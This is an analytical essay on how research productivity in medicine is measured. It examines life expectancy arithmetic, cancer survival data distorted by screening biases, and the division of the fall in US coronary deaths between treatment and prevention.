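Even when causes of death are independent, the output credited to research on one disease depends on progress against the others, so success against heart disease makes cancer research look more productive. In the constant-risk model, if one disease kills 0.5% of people a year and everything else kills 1.5%, a 2% fall in the disease's death rate adds 0.25 years to life expectancy. If the other risks halve, the same 2% fall adds 0.64 years, because a person who survives the disease now has longer to live. Real death rates rise with age, so the true effect is smaller but in the same direction.

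Recent US data provide a rough check on the formula. In *Mortality in the United States, 2024*, Xu, Murphy and colleagues (2026) report that heart disease caused 22.2% of deaths and its death rate fell by 2.8% in a year, while cancer caused 20.2% of deaths and its rate fell by 1.7%. With the Japanese figures for years lost per death (8.3 for heart disease and 13.3 for cancer), the formula gives a gain in life expectancy of about 0.05 years for each. Arias and colleagues' breakdown by cause implies gains of about 0.05 years for heart disease and 0.04 for cancer.

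### Why steady progress looks linear

The straight line in life expectancy is partly a result of how the risk of death rises with age. Among adults, this risk grows roughly exponentially, a pattern known as Gompertz's law. Suppose it rises by 10% with each year of age, and that medical progress lowers the risk at every age by 2% a year. Next year's risk at age 70.2 will then equal this year's risk at age 70, since 0.2 years of ageing adds the 2% that progress removes. Every risk moves to an age 0.2 years higher, so life expectancy rises by about 0.2 years a year:

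yearly gain in life expectancy ≈ yearly fall in death rates ÷ rise in risk per year of age = 2% ÷ 10% = 0.2 years

Life expectancy rises by 2 years per decade, which is between the postwar US gain and the gain in the countries with the highest life expectancy. The same progress is exponential when measured in death rates, which halve about every 35 years, and linear when measured in years of life.

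The 10% figure fits Sweden in 2000. In the United States in 2024, death rates rose by about 8% per year of age between the 45–54 and 75–84 age groups. A 2% fall in death rates would therefore add about 0.25 years to life expectancy there.

In this model, the average death costs about one divided by the rise in risk, or 10 years of life for Sweden. The approximation works well only when few people die young. Vaupel and Canudas Romo's results for Sweden show the difference:

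| Year | Yearly fall in death rates | Years lost per death | Gain from the average fall | Covariance | Total yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 1.9% | 22.4 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 1953 | 2.1% | 12.0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 1998 | 1.6% | 10.1 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Death rates fell at a broadly similar pace in all three years, but the yearly gain in life expectancy dropped by more than half. In 1903, 55% of the gain came from fewer deaths among children under 3, who could expect decades of life if they survived. By 1998, Sweden had few such deaths left to prevent. Swedish idea output would therefore appear to fall by a factor of 2.4 between 1903 and 1998 if measured in years of life expectancy gained, but by only about 15% if measured by the percentage fall in death rates.

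The reverse applies to Oeppen and Vaupel's record life expectancy, which rose steadily by 0.24 years a year. If deaths in the record-holding countries took away as many years of life as deaths in Sweden, and the covariance is ignored, sustaining that gain required death rates to fall by about 1.1% a year in 1903 and 2.4% a year in 1998. Progress against death rates would therefore have more than doubled in speed.

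### Why medicine has no comparable β

As with transistors, the value of β depends heavily on which series we use to measure progress. Suppose medical research effort grows by 4% a year, death rates fall by 2% a year, and life expectancy rises by 0.2 years annually, from 70 to 80.

If output is measured as the inverse of the death rate, it grows by 2% a year. Research productivity falls by 4% a year, and β is 4 ÷ 2 = 2. If output is measured as life expectancy, it grows by only about 0.27% a year, and this growth rate slowly declines. Research productivity then falls by about 4.3% a year, and β is 4.3 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 16.

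Both calculations cover the same researchers and the same patients. The yearly fall in research productivity barely changes, but β rises eightfold because life expectancy grows so slowly in percentage terms. At a gain of 0.2 years per year, life expectancy would take about 400 years to double from 80 years, whereas death rates halve in 35 years.

A β of 16 would therefore not mean that returns to research diminish much more steeply in medicine than in corn, whose β is 7.2 when research is counted narrowly and 4.5 when it is counted broadly. This is why Bloom and colleagues report no β for their health cases. The yearly declines in research productivity are easier to compare across fields, as long as the years lost per death stay fairly stable.

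### US life expectancy since 2010

US life expectancy has fallen well below the linear trend since Bloom and colleagues' data end. It was 78.7 years in 2010, and an increase of 1.8 years per decade would have brought it to 81.2 by 2024. It was actually 79.0, 2.2 years lower, although CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026) describes that figure as the country's highest on record.

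U.S. life expectancy had stopped growing before COVID-19, and the pandemic then reduced it. Tsai (2024) reports in *New Reports Confirm U.S. Life Expectancy Increased while Drug Overdose Deaths Decreased* that it was 77.5 years in 2022 and 78.4 in 2023. By 2024 it had reached 79.0, a gain of 1.5 years in two years, about four times the postwar pace. Robert Anderson, a senior statistician at the National Center for Health Statistics, told Michigan Public (2026) that the country seemed to have rebounded from the pandemic and might simply be returning to normal.

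The recovery continued in 2025. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) provisionally reports that the age-adjusted death rate fell by 4.6%, with declines in every age group. If each death takes away about 12.5 years of life, as the rise in the US risk of death with age implies, the decline would add nearly 0.6 years to life expectancy and still leave it almost 2 years below the line.

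These swings provide little evidence about medical research. According to Arias and colleagues, lower death rates from unintentional injuries, which include most drug overdoses, accounted for 45.3% of the positive contribution to life expectancy between 2023 and 2024. Lower death rates from COVID-19 accounted for 10.8%, and from homicide 5.9%. Lower death rates from heart disease and cancer together accounted for only 15.5%, although these diseases cause more than 40% of deaths.

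The length of the period also matters greatly. Between 2010 and 2024, life expectancy rose by 0.3 years, about an eighth of the postwar pace. If research effort had stayed constant, a calculation based on total life expectancy over those 14 years would put research productivity at about an eighth of the earlier trend, while one based on 2022–2024 would put it at about four times that trend. The disease-level calculations avoid most of this problem because cancer and heart disease mortality exclude overdoses and homicides. But they stop in 2006 for cancer and 2011 for heart disease, so they cannot show whether progress has slowed since.

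### Are the gains slowing elsewhere?

Oeppen and Vaupel's straight line tracks the record, meaning the highest life expectancy of any country in a given year, so a stall in one country does not refute it. They argue that a country's life expectancy can level off because the country was behind and has caught up, or because it was a leader and has fallen behind, while the record keeps rising.

Hum, Verguet and colleagues (2015) studied 166 countries from 1950 to 2010 and estimated that gains in life expectancy had slowed from 5.9 to 4.0 months a year. The slowdown could partly reflect countries catching up with the record-holders, whose life expectancy rose by three months a year. Both estimates exceed that rate, and countries cannot keep gaining on the leaders so quickly once they have nearly caught up.

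*Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* re-examines the data and challenges the record, finding that the pace of gains has varied with the source of progress. Gains were slower during the fight against cardiovascular disease than during the earlier fight against infections. This may be because, as the Swedish figures show, preventing a death in old age saves far fewer years than preventing one in childhood.

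S. Jay Olshansky and his co-authors were more pessimistic, concluding in *Nature Aging* in 2024 that large leaps in life expectancy this century were unlikely. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) reports that the study found average life expectancy rose in several long-lived countries between 1990 and 2019, but maximum lifespan did not change. In the model with a 2% fall in mortality at every age, the oldest people should also live longer. The unchanged maximum therefore suggests weaker progress at the highest ages, though it does not by itself show that average life expectancy must stop rising.

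Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Ordinary life expectancy combines the death rates of all ages in one calendar year, so no one lives through exactly those rates. Cohort life expectancy is the average length of life of people born in the same year, so researchers have to forecast death rates for those who are still alive.

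Among people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the best-performing countries rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods, applied to people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries, instead give gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, a slowdown of 37% to 52%. No cohort in the study is forecast to reach an average of 100.

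Most of the slowdown comes from childhood. The table gives the contributions of each age group in Switzerland, in years of life expectancy per birth year:

| Age | Born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000, partly forecast | Share of slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 54% |
| 5–20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 16% |
| 20–40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 18% |
| 40–60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 7% |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 5% |
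| Total | 0.52 | 0.20 | 100% |

The childhood figures are observed rather than forecast, so 70% of the Swiss slowdown has already happened. Doubling the forecast pace of mortality decline would raise the total gain to only 0.32 years, because few children now die.

The forecasts for older people are less certain. Andrade and colleagues tested five of their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose actual life expectancy they knew. The most accurate method was off by 0.36 years on average, far less than the 2.75-year gap between its later forecasts and the straight line. But one widely used method underestimated life expectancy by 2.37 years, or 79% of the gap between its own later forecasts and the line, so its forecasts are much weaker evidence of a slowdown.

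Gains in cohort life expectancy can also slow while medical progress among adults stays steady. In the earlier model, the risk of death rises by 10% with each year of age and falls by 2% with each calendar year, so a cohort's risk rises by about 8% a year as it ages. Each cohort faces risks 2% lower at every age than the cohort born a year earlier, which adds 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 years to its life expectancy. This gain is within the forecast range, so gains can fall to about half their former pace even if adult death rates keep declining by 2% a year.

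People who expect the linear trend to continue point out that experts have repeatedly announced a ceiling on life expectancy and been wrong. They can also point to the early 20th century, when epidemics and wars reduced life expectancy in individual years without slowing the long-run gains of the cohorts that lived through them. Andrade and colleagues do not claim to have found a biological limit, and they acknowledge that medical breakthroughs could make their forecasts wrong.

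But further gains will have to come mainly from older people. If each death means about 10 lost years of life, as in Sweden in 1998, death rates would have to fall by about 2.4% a year across all ages to keep up with the record trend of 0.24 years a year. Sweden's were falling by 1.6% a year.

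## Cancer: survival gains, screening and research volume

Research productivity in cancer fell by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006 if every publication on cancer counts as research effort, and by a factor of 4.8 if only clinical trials count. Bloom and colleagues found much larger falls for breast cancer. For both cancer overall and breast cancer, they measured progress by the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. That share rises when treatment improves, but also when doctors diagnose the same cancers earlier.

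### From survival rates to years of life

The survival data come from the National Cancer Institute's network of cancer registries, known as SEER. Bloom and colleagues take the five-year survival rate of patients aged 50 and over, smooth it, and convert it into a death rate:

death rate = −ln(five-year survival rate)

If half of patients survive for five years, the death rate is −ln(0.5) = 0.69. If survival improves to 60%, the death rate is 0.51, or 26% lower. Multiplying this percentage fall by cancer's share of all deaths and by the years lost per death gives the years of life saved.

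The formula for years of life saved calls for the fall in cancer's death rate across the whole population. Survival data give the fall among people who have a diagnosis. The two are linked:

cancer deaths per person = diagnoses per person × deaths per diagnosis

Five-year survival reflects only deaths per diagnosis. If a smoker quits and never develops lung cancer, there is one fewer diagnosis, so the benefit is largely missing from the output series. A screening program that finds harmless tumours raises the number of diagnoses and so lowers deaths per diagnosis. The output series then shows progress even though the number of deaths is unchanged.

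### Results for 1975–2006

The last column of the table shows the change in output, which is the rise in research effort divided by the fall in research productivity.

| Cancer and count of research | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Productivity, per year | Implied change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, publications | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | −0.6% | 2.9-fold rise |
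| All cancers, trials | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold | −5.1% | 2.9-fold rise |
| Breast cancer, publications | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | −6.8% | 28% fall |
| Breast cancer, trials | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold | −10.1% | 28% fall |

(The working paper's summary table gives slightly different yearly rates: −5.7% for all cancers by trials and −6.1% for breast cancer by publications. These don't match the paper's own totals. A 4.8-fold fall over 31 years is 5.1% a year, and an 8.2-fold fall is 6.8%. Slides that Bloom and colleagues presented in 2018 also give 5.1% and 6.8%.)

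For all cancers, the years of life saved annually almost tripled. Publications rose only slightly more than that, so research productivity barely changed, and at that rate it would take over a century to halve. Publications on trials rose almost five times as much as years of life saved, which implies that productivity halved about every 14 years. Whether cancer research became much less productive therefore depends almost entirely on which publications count as research effort.

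In their slides, Bloom and colleagues describe their findings as highly robust to the choice of output measure, because research effort has a clear trend and output has none. That describes corn and soybeans well, but output for all cancers has a strong upward trend. Breast cancer fits their description better. Its years of life saved fell by about a quarter while publications rose almost sixfold, so research productivity fell steeply.

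Neither count is clearly the right one. The broad count includes reviews, case reports and laboratory work that may never affect a patient. The narrow count covers only studies that test treatments and other interventions. Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024) attribute the reported rise in published trials to imprecise classification.

Some evidence supports using publications as a stand-in for spending. Lichtenberg (2018), in *The Impact of Public and Private Research on Premature Cancer Mortality*, compared 11 types of cancer and found that 10% more funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) went with 7.8% more government-supported papers a year later. Better-funded cancers therefore had more papers, but papers per dollar could still have changed over time. Lichtenberg also cites an estimate that the NIH lost 22% of its capacity to fund research between 2003 and 2015, a period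 when cancer publications kept increasing.

His data suggest a third possible count, of only the papers that acknowledge research funding. Across 28 types of cancer, there were about 136,000 of these papers in 1990–2001 and 300,000 in 2002–2013, a rise equivalent to 6.6% a year. The total number of papers rose by 4.5% a year. If funded papers had grown at 6.6% a year throughout the period Bloom and colleagues studied, research productivity for all cancers would have fallen by about 3% a year, roughly midway between their two results. Some of the growth in funded papers may have come only from researchers acknowledging their funders more carefully.

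### How the start date changes the result

Output for all cancers peaked around 1990 at more than 100 years of life saved per 1,000 people, then fell to around 60 in the 2000s. Since output rose 2.9-fold overall, it must have started at about 20 in 1975.

Research productivity, measured as years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial, also rose at first. It was more than 8 in 1985, up from about 5 in 1975, a level implied by the 4.8-fold fall between 1975 and 2006. By 2006 it was just over one. The decline from 1985 was about 10% a year, twice the rate measured from 1975. For breast cancer, productivity fell from around 16 years per trial in the mid-1980s to less than one.

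The start date matters even more with the broad count. If publications grew at a steady 4% a year, they rose 1.9-fold between 1990 and 2006, while output fell by about 40%. Research productivity would then have fallen by around 7% a year from 1990, compared with 0.6% a year from 1975.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may get easier to find before they get harder. This is possible, since an early discovery can open up a line of research that later runs out. But the series begins in 1975, smoothing is least reliable in the first year, and a low starting value makes later productivity look better. The spread of screening could also explain the peak around 1990.

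### How survival can rise when no one lives longer

Screening can raise five-year survival rates even when it doesn't help patients live longer, an effect epidemiologists call lead-time bias. For example, a man whose cancer will kill him at 72 might notice symptoms and get a diagnosis at 69, so he counts as a death within five years. If screening finds the cancer at 66 and the earlier treatment makes no difference, he still dies at 72 but counts as a five-year survivor.

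Another man has a tumour that grows so slowly that he would have died of something else at 80 without knowing about it. If screening finds the tumour when he is 66, he counts as a cancer patient who survived five years. This is overdiagnosis, and it raises the survival rate by adding people who were never in danger from their cancer.

Made-up figures show the effect on the output series. Screening first brings forward the diagnosis of 100 people who would otherwise have died within five years of diagnosis, so they now pass the five-year mark. It then finds 250 harmless tumours.

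| | Diagnosed | Alive after five years | Five-year survival | Death rate, −ln(survival) | Eventual cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 0.69 | 600 |
| Earlier diagnosis | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 0.51 | 600 |
| Earlier diagnosis and harmless tumours | 1,250 | 850 | 68% | 0.39 | 600 |

The death rate in the formula falls by 44%, even though the same number of people die of cancer at the same ages. If cancer causes 20% of deaths and each shortens life by 13 years, the formula gives a gain of 1.1 years per person. Spread over the 15 years in which screening becomes common, that is about 76 years of life per 1,000 people each year, more than the total output for all cancers in the 2000s.

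Screening does save some lives, so only part of the rise in survival is an illusion. Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin (2000), in *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?*, compared changes in five-year survival and death rates for 20 types of solid tumour between 1950 and 1995. Survival improved for all 20, but the types with the largest improvements were no more likely to have falling death rates. They did tend to have larger increases in diagnoses, which is expected if doctors were finding more early or harmless tumours.

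Lead-time bias raises measured survival as a screening test spreads, but adds nothing further once use levels off. Idea output is the yearly improvement in survival, so the bias inflates output only while the test is spreading. Mammography and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer spread mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, around the peak in the output series. Some of the fall in research productivity since then may therefore be due to the end of this inflation. The comparison between 1975 and 2006 is probably less affected, because screening was spreading more slowly in both years.

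Another problem is that the series for all cancers averages over types with very different survival rates. If half of patients have a cancer with 90% survival and half have one with 20%, the average is 55%. Halving the number of people who get the deadlier cancer raises the average to 67%, even though no patient's chances have changed. Less smoking can therefore raise average survival slightly by making lung cancer rarer, but the size of this effect bears little relation to the number of lives saved.

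Death rates in the whole population avoid lead-time bias. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991, partly because of lung cancer deaths caused by decades of smoking. An output series based on death rates would therefore be negative in the years when the survival series shows the fastest progress.

By contrast, the 1.7% fall that Xu and colleagues reported for 2024 saved about 45 years of life per 1,000 people. Progress against cancer, measured by death rates, has sped up since the 1980s. Whether research caused this depends on why death rates are falling.

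### Prevention, screening and treatment

Prevention and screening account for most of the US deaths averted from five major cancers since 1975, according to Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024) in *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020*. They used computer models to simulate successive generations of Americans with and without progress in each of prevention, screening and treatment. For most of the cancers, they assumed as a baseline that care stayed as it was in 1975. For lung cancer, they assumed that people kept smoking as they had before the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking.

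| Cancer | Deaths averted | Due to prevention or screening | Due to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | 98% | 2% |
| Breast | 1.03 million | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 0.94 million | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 0.36 million | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 0.16 million | 100% | negligible |
| All five | 5.94 million | 80% | 20% |

The overall 80% share for prevention and screening mostly reflects tobacco control, which alone averted 3.39 million lung cancer deaths. For the other four cancers together, prevention and screening averted 1.36 million deaths (54%) and treatment averted 1.14 million (46%).

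Breast cancer is the only case where treatment clearly accounts for most of the deaths averted. Mammography averted about 260,000 deaths, while chemotherapy, hormone treatment and drugs aimed at particular tumour types averted about 770,000. This makes breast cancer a better test of treatment research than all cancers combined, although the survival data behind the Bloom calculation still include lead time from mammography.

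The division of credit between treatment and screening depends partly on which is counted first, as with seeds and planting density in maize. Goddard and colleagues credit treatment with the deaths it would avert without screening, and screening with the additional deaths it averts once treatment is in place. Better drugs for advanced breast cancer leave fewer deaths for early detection to prevent, so counting screening first would give it a larger share of the same total.

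The 80% figure should not be extended to cancer as a whole, because the five cancers account for only 42% of cancer deaths. Goddard and colleagues left out liver, pancreatic and ovarian cancer because the available models were less mature, and they did not cover blood cancers. Treatment may matter more for some of these. In Lichtenberg's data, the years of life lost before age 75 to non-Hodgkin lymphoma fell by 30% between 1999 and 2013, although diagnoses rose by a third. Doctors do not routinely screen for this cancer, so better treatment probably explains much of the gain.

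### Do screening and tobacco control count as research output?

There is a good case for counting the lives saved by screening as research output. Researchers invented the tests, ran the trials that showed which ones save lives, and worked out who should have them and how often. PubMed's heading for tumours covers this work, so the broad count of research effort already includes it. Leaving the lives saved out of output would make cancer research look less productive than it was. The right correction is to count the deaths that screening prevents and exclude the extra survival time that comes only from earlier diagnosis.

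Smoking is harder to classify. Research established that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and without that finding governments would have had little reason to tax tobacco, ban its advertising or require warning labels. But governments still had to pass the laws, and millions of people had to quit. The key studies were also published before 1964, more than a decade before the cancer series starts.

This timing is a problem for any ratio of output to research in the same year. Counting the averted lung cancer deaths as output would mean crediting researchers working in 1990 or 2006 with the results of a few studies from the 1950s. Crediting the original studies would be fairer, but their productivity would be so high that productivity would appear to fall steeply in almost any later research. Leaving tobacco out removes 57% of the deaths that Goddard and colleagues count as averted.

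A government deciding how to reduce cancer deaths should include tobacco control, because it has saved more lives than anything else in the table. Someone testing whether new treatments are getting harder to find should compare deaths averted by treatment with research on treatment. The series that Bloom and colleagues use is closer to this second comparison, but its output includes gains from screening, and its broad measure of research effort includes work on prevention.

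Deaths and years of life also leave out other benefits of cancer research. A drug with milder side effects, or a trial showing that patients can safely have less surgery, may improve many lives without extending them. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation could be wrong if research has shifted its emphasis away from years of life. Measured productivity would fall if researchers worked more on quality of life, even if they were as successful as before.

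### Comparing types of cancer

Another way to find out what research contributes is to compare types of cancer. If new ideas matter, survival should improve most for the cancers where researchers took up the most new ideas. Lichtenberg (2018) tested this in *The Long-run Impact of New Medical Ideas on Cancer Survival and Mortality*, using survival data for 1994 and 2008.

He measured novelty with the subject headings that specialists at the National Library of Medicine attach to each paper. A paper counts as more novel if more of its headings first appeared after 1975. The measure is crude because some new headings describe old ideas. "Alcohol Drinking in College", for example, became a heading in 2016. But it seems to capture something about research. Among papers published in 2010, headings from after 1980 made up 10.5% of all headings in papers with both government and other funding, and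 4.5% in papers that acknowledged no funding.

Survival was unrelated to the novelty of papers from the previous nine years, but strongly related to the novelty of papers from 12 to 24 years earlier. Five-year survival for all cancers rose from 52.1% to 61.2% over the period, and Lichtenberg estimates that newer ideas may account for about 70% of the improvement. The estimate ranges from 94% with a 12-year lag to 48% with a 24-year lag.

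If these lags are right, the peak in years of life saved around 1990 reflects research from roughly 1966 to 1978. The Bloom method divides that peak by the number of trials published in 1990, so it compares the results of earlier research with later research effort. The lag would matter little if research had grown steadily, but cancer output rose and fell sharply, so the lag affects which years look productive.

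This design is strong because it removes both lasting differences between cancers and anything that affects all cancers equally, such as better hospitals or a healthier population. It does not remove changes that affected some cancers more than others, such as screening. A new test can bring new headings into the literature and raise measured survival through lead time, which would make the ideas look more effective than they were. Prostate cancer is the obvious concern, and excluding it makes the estimated effects somewhat smaller. They remain significant in Lichtenberg's main version, but not at the longest lags in a version that also counts a second kind of index term.

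Lichtenberg also looked at deaths, which should avoid the bias from screening, but he held the number of diagnoses constant. If screening finds many harmless tumours, diagnoses rise while deaths do not, so the cancer appears to have become less deadly. Holding diagnoses constant also leaves out the benefits of prevention. The death results are therefore less independent of the survival results than they appear.

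Lichtenberg's estimates also seem too large. He calculates that new ideas reduced premature cancer mortality, measured as years of life lost before age 80 per person under 80, by 38%, but it fell by only 8% between 1999 and 2013. He suggests that people saved from cardiovascular disease lived long enough to die of cancer. However, part of the gap appears to come from his arithmetic. He estimates that new ideas reduced the total number of years lost by 26%, then adds about 12% for population growth to reach 38%. The population would have grown anyway, so the effect per person should also be 26%.

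His other 2018 study counted papers instead of measuring their novelty. Across about 30 types of cancer, each additional 1,000 funded papers was associated with a 1.3% fall, twelve years later, in years of life lost before age 75. Papers without acknowledged funding had no detectable effect. He estimates that without the funded papers of 1987–2001, Americans would have lost 566,000 (12.8%) more years of life to cancer in 2013.

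This is evidence that research saves lives, but it can't show whether research productivity fell, because the equation assumes that it stayed constant:

ln(years of life lost) = −0.013 × thousands of funded papers + other terms

Every 1,000 papers reduce the years lost by the same percentage, whether a field already has 5,000 papers or 50,000. Researchers published about 16,700 funded papers on breast cancer in 1990–2001 and 44,700 in 2002–2013. At that rate, and with a twelve-year lag, the first group should have reduced the years lost by about 20% between 2001 and 2013, and the second should reduce them by 44% between 2013 and 2025. Testing for diminishing returns would require estimating the effect of 1,000 papers separately for earlier and later periods.

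In the novelty study, the share of headings in cancer papers that were less than 25 years old fell from 7.1% in 1995–2005 to 6.3% in 2010–2015. Citing Bloom and colleagues, Lichtenberg suggests that research effort may not have grown fast enough to offset falling productivity. Alternatively, paper counts may overstate the growth of useful effort, because a smaller share of each paper's content is new. Research productivity would then have fallen less than those counts imply.

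Lichtenberg and Krstovski (2025), in *The impact of biomedical innovation on US mortality, 1999–2019*, extended the approach to more than 800 diseases. They used the headings of 27 million papers and found that premature mortality fell more for diseases whose literature had newer headings. They concluded that age-adjusted death rates would not have declined at all without biomedical innovation. In their account, less smoking and more education also lowered mortality, while obesity and chronic illness raised it. Their method links each disease only to research on that disease, so it misses cases where research on one condition prevents deaths from another, as when treating high blood pressure prevents a stroke.

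## Heart disease: treatment, prevention and research volume

For heart disease, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by deaths in the whole population instead of survival after diagnosis, because much of the fall in deaths came from people who never developed the disease. They used the crude death rate at ages 55 to 64, the number of heart disease deaths in that age group divided by the number of people in it. The rate is crude because it isn't adjusted for the mix of ages, which changes little within a ten-year band.

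If prevention halves the number of people who get heart disease and better treatment halves the share of patients who die of it, deaths fall by 75%. A series based on patients' survival, like the one for cancer, would show only the 50% fall due to treatment. Prevention has mattered in practice. Waqas, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *CDC WONDER*, link changes in risk factors to a fall in the number of heart attacks.

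The population death rate also avoids lead-time bias. But unlike the cancer measure, it includes the full effects of smoking, diet and weight, whether or not research influenced them.

The age band excludes the older people among whom most heart disease deaths occur, but this made little difference to the measured decline until 2010. According to CDC's *Death rates for diseases of heart*, the rate fell between 1970 and 2010 by 71% at ages 55–64, 74% at 65–74 and 68% at 75–84. Only people aged 85 and over had a much smaller fall, of 46%.

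### Results for 1968–2011

| Count of research | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Productivity, per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | −3.7% | 19 years |
| Clinical trials | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold | −7.2% | 10 years |

In both rows, research productivity fell by only slightly more than research effort rose, so the years of life saved annually were about 4% lower at the end than at the start. In between, they rose and fell several times, staying between about 120 and 200 per 1,000 people, with no large trend. Nearly all of the decline in research productivity therefore comes from growth in the number of publications or trials, and the size of the decline depends on how well those counts measure research effort.

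If research productivity had stayed constant, progress would have had to be much faster. The death rate at ages 55–64 fell by 2.7% a year in the 1970s. Five times that pace is about 14% a year, which would halve the death rate in under five years. To match the growth in trials, the death rate would have had to fall by about 66% a year.

The flat output series partly reflects the formula for years of life saved, because the disease's share of all deaths shrinks as it becomes less deadly relative to others. The CDC's figures for ages 55–64 show how much the unit matters:

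| Period | Death rate at start, per 100,000 | Yearly fall, in percent | Yearly fall, in deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 804 | 0.9% | 6.6 |
| 1960–1970 | 738 | 1.2% | 8.6 |
| 1970–1980 | 652 | 2.7% | 15.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 494 | 2.9% | 12.7 |
| 1990–2000 | 367 | 3.4% | 10.6 |
| 2000–2010 | 261 | 3.3% | 7.5 |
| 2010–2016 | 187 | −0.3% (a rise) | −0.5 (a rise) |

Between the 1970s and the 2000s, progress against heart disease sped up by a fifth when measured in percentage terms but slowed by half when measured in deaths per 100,000. Given a 5.1-fold rise in publications, research productivity would have fallen by both measures, about 4-fold by the first and 11-fold by the second. If research is measured by the number of trials instead, the falls would be about 20-fold and 51-fold.

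The starting date also matters because the Bloom series begins just as progress was speeding up. Leighton (2015), in *Explaining the decline of coronary heart disease mortality in the United States*, describes how mortality from coronary heart disease, the main form of heart disease, levelled off in the 1960s and then began to fall. A series starting in the 1950s would show the percentage fall in the death rate nearly quadrupling by the 2000s, which would offset much of the growth in research. However, research also grew between the 1950s and 1968, and changes in how officials classified causes of death make the early figures less comparable.

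### Dividing the fall in coronary deaths

Ford, Ajani and colleagues (2007), in *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000*, calculated how many Americans aged 25 to 84 would have died of coronary disease in 2000 if the death rate at each age had stayed at its 1980 level. They found that there would have been 341,745 more deaths than the 337,658 that occurred. They then used a model called IMPACT to divide these averted deaths between medical treatments and changes in risk factors.

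For each treatment, the calculation is

deaths prevented = patients × share treated × risk of dying within a year × percentage reduction in that risk

For example, about 102,280 men aged 55 to 64 went to hospital with a heart attack in 2000, and 84% of them received aspirin. Their risk of dying within a year was 5.4%, and trials had found that aspirin reduced it by 15%. Aspirin therefore prevented 102,280 × 0.84 × 0.054 × 0.15 = 696 deaths in this group.

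Ford and colleagues subtracted the benefit of treatments already in use in 1980. To allow for patients who don't take their medicine, they assumed that 70% of patients with symptoms and 50% of those without symptoms took effective doses outside hospital. When patients received several treatments, they multiplied the remaining risks instead of adding the reductions. Two drugs that separately cut the risk of death by 15% and 23% therefore cut it by 35% when taken together, rather than 38%.

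The calculation for risk factors starts with the deaths in 1980. Among women aged 55 to 64, coronary disease caused 26,352 deaths that year, and average systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) then fell by 3.09 points by 2000. Earlier research had found that a fall of 20 points halves the death rate, or about 3.5% for each point. The estimate is

deaths prevented = (1 − e^(−0.035 × 3.09)) × 26,352 = 2,701

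For conditions that people either have or don't have, such as diabetes, Ford and colleagues estimated the share of deaths due to the condition:

share of deaths = P × (RR − 1) ÷ [1 + P × (RR − 1)]

Here P is the proportion of people with the condition and RR is their risk of death relative to everyone else's. Among men aged 65 to 74, the prevalence of diabetes rose from 14.5% to 20.7%, and diabetics had 1.93 times the risk. The share of coronary deaths due to diabetes therefore rose from 11.9% to 16.1%. Multiplying the increase by the 123,055 deaths in 1980 gives about 5,170 additional deaths.

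Adding up the results for every group gives the following division:

| Cause | Share of the fall in deaths |
|---|---|
| Drugs and rehabilitation after a heart attack or artery surgery | 11% |
| Initial treatment of heart attacks and unstable angina | 10% |
| Treatment of heart failure | 9% |
| Surgery and stents for chronic angina | 5% |
| Blood pressure drugs and preventive statins | 12% |
| **All treatments** | **47%** |
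| Lower cholesterol | 24% |
| Lower blood pressure | 20% |
| Less smoking | 12% |
| More physical activity | 5% |
| Higher body weight | −8% |
| More diabetes | −10% |
| **All risk factors** | **44%** |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding, and about 10% of the fall remains unexplained.)

The treatment figure is much less certain than the risk-factor figure. When Ford and colleagues set every input to its lowest or highest plausible value, the estimate of deaths prevented ranged from 58,000 to 347,000 for treatments and from 117,000 to 198,000 for changes in risk factors. These ranges are probably too wide, since the errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction. The treatment estimate may also be too high, because drugs often work less well in ordinary practice than in trials.

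The even split includes blood pressure drugs and preventive statins as treatments, although most people who take them don't have heart disease. Moving them to prevention changes the division to about 35% for treating existing disease and 56% for prevention. This supports Bloom and colleagues' decision not to measure heart disease by patients' survival.

### How much of the improvement came from drugs?

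Blood pressure and cholesterol can fall because people eat better or because they take drugs. To avoid counting the drugs twice, Ford and colleagues based the risk-factor estimates on people who weren't taking any. Guo, Cutler and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Why Have We Been Dying Less from Coronary Heart Disease* that this approach has a problem, because the untreated group changes as more people start treatment.

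Suppose one person in ten has a blood pressure of 180 and the rest have 120, for an average of 126. If the people with 180 start taking a drug, the average among the untreated drops to 120, although nobody in that group has become healthier. The model would attribute the six-point fall to changes outside medicine and also attribute the deaths prevented by the drug to the drug.

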